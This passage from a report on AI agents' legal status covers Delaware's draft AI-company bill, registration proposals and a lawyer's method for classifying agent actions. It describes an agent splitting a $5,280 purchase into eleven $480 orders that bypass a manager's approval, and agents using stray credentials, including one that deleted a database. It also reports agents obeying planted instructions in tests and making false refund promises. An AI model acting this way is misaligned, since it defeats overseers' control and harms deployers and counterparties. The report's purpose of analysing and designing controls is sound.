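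In return, if the AIC had enough capital when its agent placed the order, the yard cannot hold the member liable under agency law or merely because the AIC was the member's instrument. The member loses this protection if they used the AIC for fraud or a wilful violation of law, or let it trade outside its stated purpose when they knew or should have known.

Before dealing with the yard, the AIC must disclose who its member is, that liability is limited, when the test will end and where to complain. If the yard then goes ahead, it accepts that only Delaware's Court of Chancery can hear a dispute, so it would have to pursue even a $20,000 claim outside Ohio. The draft also defines a counterparty as an entity, which excludes individuals, so an AIC could sell chairs to a hotel company but apparently not to a family.

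One clause of the draft addresses whose knowledge counts when software makes a deal, a question the Singapore judges in *Quoine* had to work around. It presumes that the AIC knows whatever its agent has stored or can derive from its training. If the agent bought a $900 motor for $9, the seller could argue that the agent could have worked out the normal price, and the AIC would have to rebut the presumption that it knew of the mistake.

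The bill was still a draft on 19 November, according to Quinn, and nobody had introduced it in the General Assembly. WHYY's *Legal experts question who's liable as Delaware pursues AI-run companies idea* reports that lawmakers are expected to take it up in January, and it would need three-fifths of each chamber because it imposes a tax. James Comer, chair of the U.S. House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor on 26 October to request documents about the plan (TechSpot, *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies*, 2026).

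Some of the concern is about who is behind the plan. Nay founded Norm Ai, the company leading the state's private partners, and The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* notes that he presented the plan jointly with the official who would run it. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying Norm Ai. The draft would also exempt records participants submit from Delaware's freedom of information law. The yard could find an AIC's member and address for legal papers in public filings, but it could not use that law to see other suppliers' complaints.

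### Registration that creates the entity

*Agents, Inc* (Werbach, 2026) proposes attaching legal status to an agent's registration instead of to a company around it. Registration would be a "constitutive act" that creates a new kind of legal object, much as filing a certificate creates a corporation. The framework is an academic proposal, not a bill, and Werbach designed it to attract volunteers without a government mandate.

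Registration has three tiers. Basic registration gives the agent a unique identifier. Standard registration creates the new legal object, with defined attributes and with legal protections as a reward for registering. Full registration also requires a surety bond, a third party's promise to pay if the agent's side doesn't. The bond is held through a smart contract, a program that can release the money automatically. Disputes are handled through a required Ricardian contract, which people can read as a legal document and software can process.

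The bond is the valuable part for the yard. If a fully registered agent with a $15,000 bond left the invoice unpaid, the yard could collect up to that sum without finding anyone's bank account, though it might have to share with other creditors. At the basic tier, it would have only an identifier to trace. The middle, standard tier is worrying because Werbach uses limited liability as an incentive to register. If an agent's owner gets it at that tier, the yard could be unable to claim the owner's assets and have no bond to collect from. Courts could pierce the veil in cases of abuse, which Werbach keeps as a backstop, but the yard would have to sue. It would be safer to give limited liability only to agents that have posted the bond.

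Werbach also expects registration to give insurers the information they need to cover AI agents. An insurer that can see an agent's record can price the risk that the agent will make mistakes. A supplier may care more about the insurance policy than about the agent's legal status.

### What a new debtor would add

Hadfield and colleagues use the name "A-corp" for a company that humans create and own but only agents operate. They see some advantages in this form, because a legal person can owe taxes and duties, and suppliers may be reluctant to deal with an agent they cannot sue. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez add that if America offers no lawful form for agent-run business, that business will move offshore and onto anonymous networks that no court can reach.

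The benefit is easiest to see in tracing, because an AIC has to give its name and its member's name before it orders anything. But a registry or a simple duty of disclosure could provide the same names without limiting anyone's liability.

The yard can also sue the deployer already, once it knows who that is. An AIC adds a required amount of capital but removes the ordinary claim against the company that put the agent to work. Whether the yard benefits depends on who would otherwise have owed it the money. It is better off dealing with an AIC that has $70,000 than with a struggling workshop that has $3,000 in the bank, but worse off than with a national furniture chain that runs the agent directly, with all its assets exposed. The chain therefore has a reason to move its riskiest dealings into an AIC. Hadfield and colleagues warn of much the same danger, that companies could escape liability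 by passing it to an agent.

WHYY quotes David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, who called the Delaware plan "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability". Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state was trying to define where liability lands, not to shield anyone from it. The draft does both, making the AIC liable and shielding the member, so the dispute is over whether the capital rules make up for the shield.

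The AIC's disclosure is more likely to protect the yard than a stranger, because the yard can read it and then ask for payment in advance or a guarantee from the member. A rival business that the AIC's agent defames has no contract with the AIC and had no chance to ask for either. The draft requires applicants to describe the risks to outsiders like this but leaves insurance optional. Requiring insurance for their claims would fill the gap.

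### Attribution without personhood

Gervais and Nay argue that the law can deal with what AI systems do without treating them as persons. Courts can attribute an agent's conduct to identifiable human principals under existing rules, including agency law, the statutes on electronic agents, and the rule that employers are liable for their employees' wrongs.

Contracts require an intention to be bound, and nobody at the workshop intended this particular order. Gervais and Nay argue that the law has always judged intention by words and conduct, not private thoughts. In *Lucy v. Zehmer*, a 1954 Virginia case, a man who had signed away his farm said he had been joking. The court held him to the sale because his words and conduct had reasonably conveyed a serious offer. Gervais and Nay, like UETA's drafters, find the intention behind an electronic agent's order in the decision to use the agent.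 So the workshop owes the $20,000 whether or not the software intended anything by its order.

Attribution works well for the invoice, but less well when no principal can be found or when the human has withdrawn from the company, as Bayern describes. It requires someone who can be held responsible, and making the software a legal person wouldn't provide money to pay a claim either.

Nay co-wrote *The Phantom Agent* and also sponsors the AIC. These positions are formally consistent, because the AIC makes a company the legal person and gives the software no rights of its own. But *The Phantom Agent* relies on existing agency law to hold the people who use an agent responsible, and the Delaware draft stops that law from reaching the member of a well-funded AIC. That exception needs a separate justification. The sponsors answer that the shield applies only within a supervised test and that the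 company's capital is there to meet claims in place of the member. That is a reasonable basis for an experiment if the minimum capital is high enough.

### Do the four tests matter here?

Reach, commitment, reliance and reversibility do not show whether a system owes debts itself. The workshop's agent can satisfy all four with one order. It contacts the yard, binds the workshop, and leads the yard to cut the oak to size, which cannot be undone, but the agent itself owes nothing. An AIC would owe Delaware its $1,000 annual tax even if its agent had never sent a message to anyone.

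The commitment test comes closest to covering these systems because it identifies whose obligation an action creates, but it can only identify debtors the law already recognises. A legislature has to add any new debtor by giving it the legal capacity to own property, owe debts and be sued. Whether suppliers should deal with that debtor then depends on its assets and insurance.

The tests could still help set those amounts. Delaware's draft leaves the minimum capital to the Secretary of State and contains no formula. An AIC that buys returnable drills and pays at the checkout could manage with little capital. One that orders oak cut to size on 30 days' credit should have cash or a bond to cover all its unpaid orders, because the yard can't resell the planks if the company fails.

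## Classifying a real deployment step by step

A company lawyer can classify an AI agent in five steps:

1. Choose the unit to classify. The best one is a single kind of action that the agent's permissions allow, such as ordering timber.
2. List the tools, credentials and spending limits behind that action.
3. Apply the four tests.
4. Record the answers, with the reasons and the money at stake.
5. Decide which changes will require a new review.

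The third step combines the tests into one rule. An agent is an economic actor for a particular action if the action reaches another legal person and either commits the deployer or gives that person reason to rely on it. Reversibility doesn't change the classification, but it affects how closely someone should supervise the action.

Guidance published in 2026 helps with much of this. The most detailed is IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), in which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority advises organisations that deploy agents. In the United States, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, asked how companies should identify agents and control their access. Their concept paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) drew more than 600 formal responses,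 according to Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. The project still has questions rather than answers. Its web page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, links to a summary of the comments and invites more, but offers no practice guide yet. (NIST now writes "SI", for "Super Intelligence", instead of "AI".)

Neither IMDA nor NIST resolves the third step. IMDA wants deployers to manage risk, and lists a contract or sale as an example of a hard-to-reverse action. NIST's project covers agents inside an enterprise and leaves agents from untrusted outsiders for later, so it would not help a timber yard decide whether to trust an order from a stranger's agent.

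### What to classify

The AI model is too broad a unit to classify. The furniture maker could use one model both to sort invoices and to order oak, and a single label would be wrong for one of the two jobs.

A whole agent can also be too broad a unit to classify. Anthropic's shopkeeping agent, Claudius, dealt with its customers directly but needed a human to buy its stock. Some companies also run many agents as one system. IMDA describes Stability Solutions, whose 26 agents archive information, write code and fix network problems. When the company built an agent to answer outsiders' questions, it restricted the agent's data and had employees vet outside messages before the agent received them. One label for the whole system would have hidden that this agent needed these precautions.

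A running copy is too small and short-lived to classify separately. Arbel and colleagues point out that even one conversation with a language model can move between chips in different parts of the world. Copies of the purchasing system also share permissions, so a lawyer who classified each one would repeat the same answers.

A single completed action is easier to identify. Anthropic used it as the unit in its study of agent autonomy because it could not reliably link a customer's separate requests into one session. But the lawyer needs an answer before the agent acts, and Anthropic acknowledges that looking at actions in isolation cannot show how they combine over time.

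The best starting point is the kind of action and its permissions. "Order timber from approved yards, up to £5,000 an order, without review" is narrow enough to have one answer to each test, and the lawyer can write it down before the agent starts work. Orders up to £50,000 with a manager's approval are a different kind of action and need their own line, even if the same agent places them.

When listing an agent's actions, its permissions matter more than its instructions. Kolt quotes the legal scholar Tamar Frankel, who observed that people who act for others could use their power for more purposes than they are allowed to. An AI agent's prompt describes its purpose, and its permissions determine its power. If an agent is prompted to "only compare prices" but has a login with a saved payment card, the lawyer should list ordering as one of its actions.

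IMDA similarly distinguishes an agent's "action-space", which is what its tools and permissions let it do, from its autonomy, which is how freely it decides what to do. Autonomy affects how often the agent makes mistakes but has little effect on its classification.

### Listing tools, credentials and limits

For each tool, the list should show whether the agent can only read or can also change things, and whether the tool works in a sealed test area, on the company's systems or on somebody else's. A tool that can only read the stock database needs one line, but a web browser needs many, because an agent that can click and type can do nearly anything a person can do on a website. For the browser, the lawyer should list the sites the agent can open and the accounts it can log in to.

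An agent may also go to sites nobody intended. IMDA reports on tests by Google and Singapore government agencies in which an agent operated a computer through its screen. When the testers planted harmful instructions in a chatbot's replies, the agent sometimes obeyed them and visited arbitrary web addresses. A fixed list of permitted sites reduces that risk and makes the lawyer's answers more reliable.

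An agent's credentials often let it do more than its job description covers. Suppose the furniture maker's buyer has a login for a timber yard's ordering page, with £20,000 of credit, and lends it to the agent. The prompt limits the agent to £5,000, but the page will accept an order for £20,000. The higher figure belongs on the list until the company gives the agent its own login with a lower limit.

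Lending the login causes another problem, because both companies' records will show that the buyer placed the order. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the concept paper's authors, warns that sharing credentials leaves gaps in accountability and that agents may find forgotten credentials and use them to gain more access. The agent at PocketOS similarly used a stray token to delete a database. The search for credentials should therefore include old configuration files and logs, as well as the credentials the company meant to give the agent.

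The lawyer needs to know the spending limit per order, the number of orders allowed, and how the company enforces each limit. Sheppard Mullin's *When AI Clicks “Pay”* recommends checking that the user has authorised the type of transaction, its frequency and its amount. A payment card's limit does not cover purchases on credit, so if a tool dealer invoices the Ohio workshop at the end of the month, a $500 card limit won't stop the agent from ordering a $5,000 saw.

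IMDA prefers limits built into the system over limits written in a prompt. If the ordering software rejects orders above £5,000, the lawyer can use that figure as the limit. If only the prompt mentions £5,000, the lawyer should record it as an instruction and look for the real limit elsewhere.

Baker McKenzie notes that permissions, credentials, instructions and system access may also help show what authority a company gave an agent. The same list could therefore matter in a dispute with a supplier, which is a good reason to keep it accurate.

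### Seven cases

The lawyer should start with the reach test, because an action that reaches nobody outside the company cannot make the agent an economic actor under the combined rule. The seven cases in the table are invented. An asterisk marks an answer that a reasonable lawyer could dispute.

| What the agent does | Reach | Commitment | Reliance | Irreversible | Economic actor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
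| Deletes old design files that have no backup | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Drafts timber orders that a buyer reads and sends | No* | No* | No | No | No |
| Buys a £90 drill from a shop with a 30-day refund policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | No* | Yes |
| Wrongly tells a customer that she can return a made-to-order sofa | Yes | No* | Yes | No* | Yes |
| Pays a supplier's invoice in stablecoin | Yes | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | Yes |
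| Reads public price lists | No* | No* | No | No | No |
| Moves £200,000 from one subsidiary to another | Yes* | Yes | Yes* | No* | Yes |

If meeting any one test were enough, five of the seven would be economic actors, including the agent that deletes files and deals with nobody. If an agent had to meet all four tests, only the stablecoin payer would qualify, and the £200,000 transfer would be left out. Under the combined rule, four qualify: the drill buyer, the support agent, the stablecoin payer and the agent that moves money between subsidiaries.

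**Draft orders.** If the buyer's approval is only a formality, both disputed answers change to yes and the agent becomes an economic actor.

A refund on the drill returns the company's £90 but doesn't cover the shop's costs, and after 30 days the purchase can no longer be reversed. If nobody checks the agent's purchases until the end of the quarter, many will be past the refund date, so the lawyer should treat them as irreversible from the start.

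The company's terms rule out returns on made-to-order furniture such as the sofa. If the customer got the wrong answer before she ordered, a court might treat it as part of the bargain, and the answer to the commitment question would then be yes. If she had already bought the sofa, the wrong answer looks more like a plain mistake. The label is the same either way, because customers can be expected to act on what a shop tells them about refunds.

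Its reversibility is also arguable. IMDA counts sending a communication as irreversible, and nobody can unsend the message. But the company can correct it before the customer orders or take the sofa back afterwards, though it can't return the old sofa she gave away to make room.

The **stablecoin payment** creates no new debt, because the furniture maker owed the money before the agent acted. It still meets the commitment test, which includes actions that end an obligation. The last answer is open to dispute only because the supplier could choose to send a refund.

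Both disputed answers may change to yes if the agent has to click "I agree" to see the price lists. A lawyer who decides to ignore ordinary access terms in the classification should write that exception down.

If the boundary is drawn around the corporate group, a transfer between subsidiaries does not meet the reach test, and the agent counts as a tool. Reliance is also arguable. The receiving company may use the money to pay its rent, but the same finance staff run both companies and know why the money arrived. The group can reverse the transfer while both companies are solvent. If the receiving company fails before the transfer is reversed, its creditors may have a claim on the money.

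These disputes could change the label in only three cases: the draft orders, the price lists and the subsidiaries. The lawyer should spend time on the facts of those cases. Arguing over whether the refund promise was a contract term would not change the label.

### Recording the result

A useful record is short enough for the purchasing staff to read. For the furniture maker's timber orders, it might contain the following invented entries:

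| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responsible company | The workshop company, not the shop company |
| Action | Orders timber from four approved yards without review |
| Tools and credentials | Ordering software, with the agent's own login |
| Limits | £5,000 an order and 20 orders a month; the software rejects anything above either limit |
| Tests | Reach, commitment and reliance: yes. Irreversible: yes for oak cut to size |
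| Label | Economic actor |
| Person in charge | Head of purchasing |
| New review | After any change to the tools, yards, limits or login, and every six months |

The lawyer should also record the reasons for each "no" answer. Writing "internal tool because it cannot log in or submit a form", rather than just "internal tool", shows anyone who later wants to change the system which changes would make the label wrong.

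IMDA recommends giving each agent its own verifiable identity and tying that identity to a person, a department or a supervising agent. The company should list all these identities in one catalogue and note whether each agent is acting independently or for a particular user. In a corporate group, the catalogue should also name the company each agent acts for.

Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should be fixed or last only for one task. For this purpose, the entry should be permanent and the credential temporary. If the agent needs a yard's ordering page for an hour, its login can expire after that, but the company may need to find out years later who placed the order.

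The record describes what the agent may do, so a separate log has to show what it did, including the instruction it followed and the details of each transaction. Sheppard Mullin expects companies that can explain a purchase this way to do better in disputes.

### What the money adds to the label

Two agents can have the same label and need very different supervision. Suppose the Ohio workshop has a buying agent that can place 200 orders a month at up to $500 each. It also has a support agent that handles 40,000 chats a month. In 0.5% of those chats, the support agent promises a refund or discount, worth $120 on average, that the workshop does not offer. These figures are invented.

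The buying agent can spend at most $100,000 a month (200 × $500). The support agent makes 200 wrong promises (40,000 × 0.005), which would cost $24,000 (200 × $120) if the workshop honoured them all. Both agents are economic actors, and the buying agent appears to be about four times as risky.

However, the $100,000 is a ceiling, while the $24,000 is an estimate of what mistakes will cost in an ordinary month. Most of the buying agent's orders will be for things the workshop wants. If 2% of them, or four orders, are mistakes, the workshop loses at most $2,000 on the purchases, even if everything it receives is worthless. By that measure, the support agent's mistakes cost at least twelve times as much.

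The cost of the support agent's wrong promises also has no ceiling, because no payment system will reject a promise. If an update raises the agent's error rate from 0.5% to 2%, the monthly cost rises to $96,000. The estimate is uncertain too. If staff read 1,000 chats and find five wrong promises, the true rate could plausibly be between about 0.2% and 1.2%, or roughly $10,000 to $58,000 a month. The workshop would need to read more chats before using the estimate to set aside money or buy insurance.

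If the ordering software enforces only the monthly limit, the buying agent could place all 200 orders, and run up the month's entire potential loss, in one night. A limit of 50 orders a week, with a manager's check at the end of each week, would lower its maximum spending between checks to $25,000.

The company's cost also differs from the harm to other people. If only a quarter of the customers insist on what the support agent promised, the workshop pays $6,000 and the other customers go without $18,000 they had reason to expect. If customers stopped complaining, a company that looked only at its own losses would think its chatbot had become safer.

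Internal tools need estimates as well. The agent that deletes design files could destroy a year's work without dealing with anyone. IMDA describes how Dayos, an automation company, handled this with an agent for its internal IT requests. Dayos scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, went to the agent, with a sample audited every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent could diagnose the problem but needed an engineer's approval to fix it. The agent did not handle the last 10%, which included security changes. All of these requests were internal, so a company that supervised only its economic actors would have missed them.

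### Changes that call for a new review

A classification can become wrong if the system changes and nobody updates the record. Suppose an employee gives the furniture maker's price reader a form-filling tool so that it can see prices the yards show only on request. The system begins requesting quotes from yards, but the record still describes it as read-only.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what will trigger a review. Its examples include new models, changes to tools, a new business context, strange behaviour and changes in the law. It suggests a light review for small changes to a prompt and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. For classifying the deployment, a new tool deserves more attention than a new model. A different model may make more mistakes, which changes the estimate of losses, but it cannot order timber without a way to place orders.

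Booth and colleagues ask whether a company's access rules could adjust automatically when an agent gains a new tool. Until that works reliably, it is safer to block any tool that is missing from the record. IMDA describes a similar step in Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, which requires users to confirm that they trust a new outside tool server before its first use. Singapore's government technology agency went further when it introduced coding agents in October 2025, and at first allowed no such servers.

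Blocking new tools won't catch every change, because other companies can change what an existing tool does. If a timber yard adds a "buy now" button to its price list and the furniture maker's agent is logged in with a saved card, the agent can now place an order from a page it could previously only read. A weekly comparison of the record with the agent's log would reveal the first order after it was placed, while a login that can't buy anything would prevent it.

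### Eleven orders of $480

Suppose the Ohio workshop requires a manager's approval for any order over $500. Its agent is equipping a new room and needs eleven workbenches at $480 each, for a total of $5,280. A single order would need the manager's approval. The agent places eleven separate orders instead, and all of them go through.

The agent may have bypassed the manager unintentionally. If a large order fails and a smaller one succeeds, software that keeps trying until it finishes the job may split the purchase into smaller orders. Either way, the workshop's manager has lost the chance to question a $5,280 purchase.

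The agent's label was correct throughout. The $100,000 monthly ceiling still holds, since each workbench counts as one of the 200 orders. The mistake was to treat "$500 an order" as "$500 without approval". Splitting purchases in the same way could keep an economic actor off a registry that exempted purchases below a certain size.

To find split orders, the workshop has to total its orders by seller, job and period. A cap of $1,000 per seller per week would let the agent buy two workbenches, for $960 in total, but not a third. The agent could still buy one workbench from each of eleven sellers, so the workshop also needs a budget for the whole job.

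Terminal 3, a data privacy company, does something similar with its payroll agent. According to IMDA, the human resources director caps the combined bank transfer before each monthly run at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware blocks anything beyond what the director has authorised. Because the cap applies to the total, splitting the payroll into smaller payments would not get around it.

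Adding up orders will also produce false alarms. Eleven orders of $480 could be for eleven unrelated repairs, and a manager who has to investigate every such group will soon stop looking carefully. If each order has a job number, the manager can see in a few seconds whether the orders belong together.

### Approvals in three seconds

If a buyer approves 200 orders in ten minutes, each one gets three seconds on average. That may be enough to approve a repeat order for sandpaper, but it is not enough to compare a £4,800 timber order with a production plan. IMDA suggests tracking response times and rejection rates, and looking for reviewers whose habits differ sharply from their colleagues'.

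Asking for more approvals, the usual remedy, can make the problem worse. NIST warns of "consent fatigue", in which people click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving. The system should also refuse to act when no approver is available. Otherwise, an agent meant only to draft purchases will make them itself whenever the human buyer is away.

Supervision also changes as people get used to an agent. Anthropic found that new users of its coding agent, Claude Code, let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. People who had used it for 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they were still paying attention.

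That may be a sensible way to supervise code, where a user can often stop the agent and repair the damage. It is less suitable for timber orders, because stopping the agent after it has sent an order is too late to keep its activity internal. The lawyer should therefore check the approval settings again after a few months, when the staff have begun to trust the system.

Anthropic also found that 73% of the actions in its wider sample appeared to involve a human in some way. This is weak evidence of how carefully those people looked, and a company can't infer from it that its own approvals are genuine.

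### When one agent passes work to another

Suppose the Ohio workshop has a planning agent that reads stock levels and messages other agents but cannot buy anything. It tells the purchasing agent that the workshop needs twenty clamps, and the purchasing agent orders them. The planning agent looks internal if judged by its list of tools, but its message caused the purchase.

The lawyer should add "ask the purchasing agent to buy" to the planning agent's actions and give it the same answers as buying. An exception makes sense if the purchasing agent checks each request against something independent, such as a stock target set by a manager, because the planning agent is then closer to suggesting a purchase than making one.

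IMDA advises that an agent's authority should generally be non-transferable and should not exceed that of the person who granted it. It also recommends recording each grant of authority, but acknowledges that current identity systems have difficulty with agents that create other agents. NIST points to a draft specification, Transaction Tokens, meant to carry details of the original permission along the chain of agents so that each passes on less authority than it received.

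Giving each helper agent less authority than the agent that created it does not necessarily limit their combined authority. If an agent with a $500 budget creates five helpers and gives each of them $400, together the helpers can spend $2,000. The budget should apply to the whole job, so that every agent's purchases are deducted from the same $500.

Passing work to another company's agent is itself a dealing. If the workshop's agent asks a haulage firm's agent to collect the clamps, the request reaches another legal person and may commit the workshop to pay for the journey. The workshop can't inspect the haulage firm's system, so it should log the exact request and the reply.

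Booth and colleagues ask how a company could trace every action in such a chain back to a human's authorisation, using records that nobody can alter. Arbel and colleagues propose a strict rule for the AI-run companies they would like to create. An official act would legally count as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The AI agent in charge could give its subordinates narrow permissions to use that certificate.

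Under current law, the Ohio workshop might well have to pay for clamps that one of its helpers ordered without a certificate, because the dealer had no reason to expect one.
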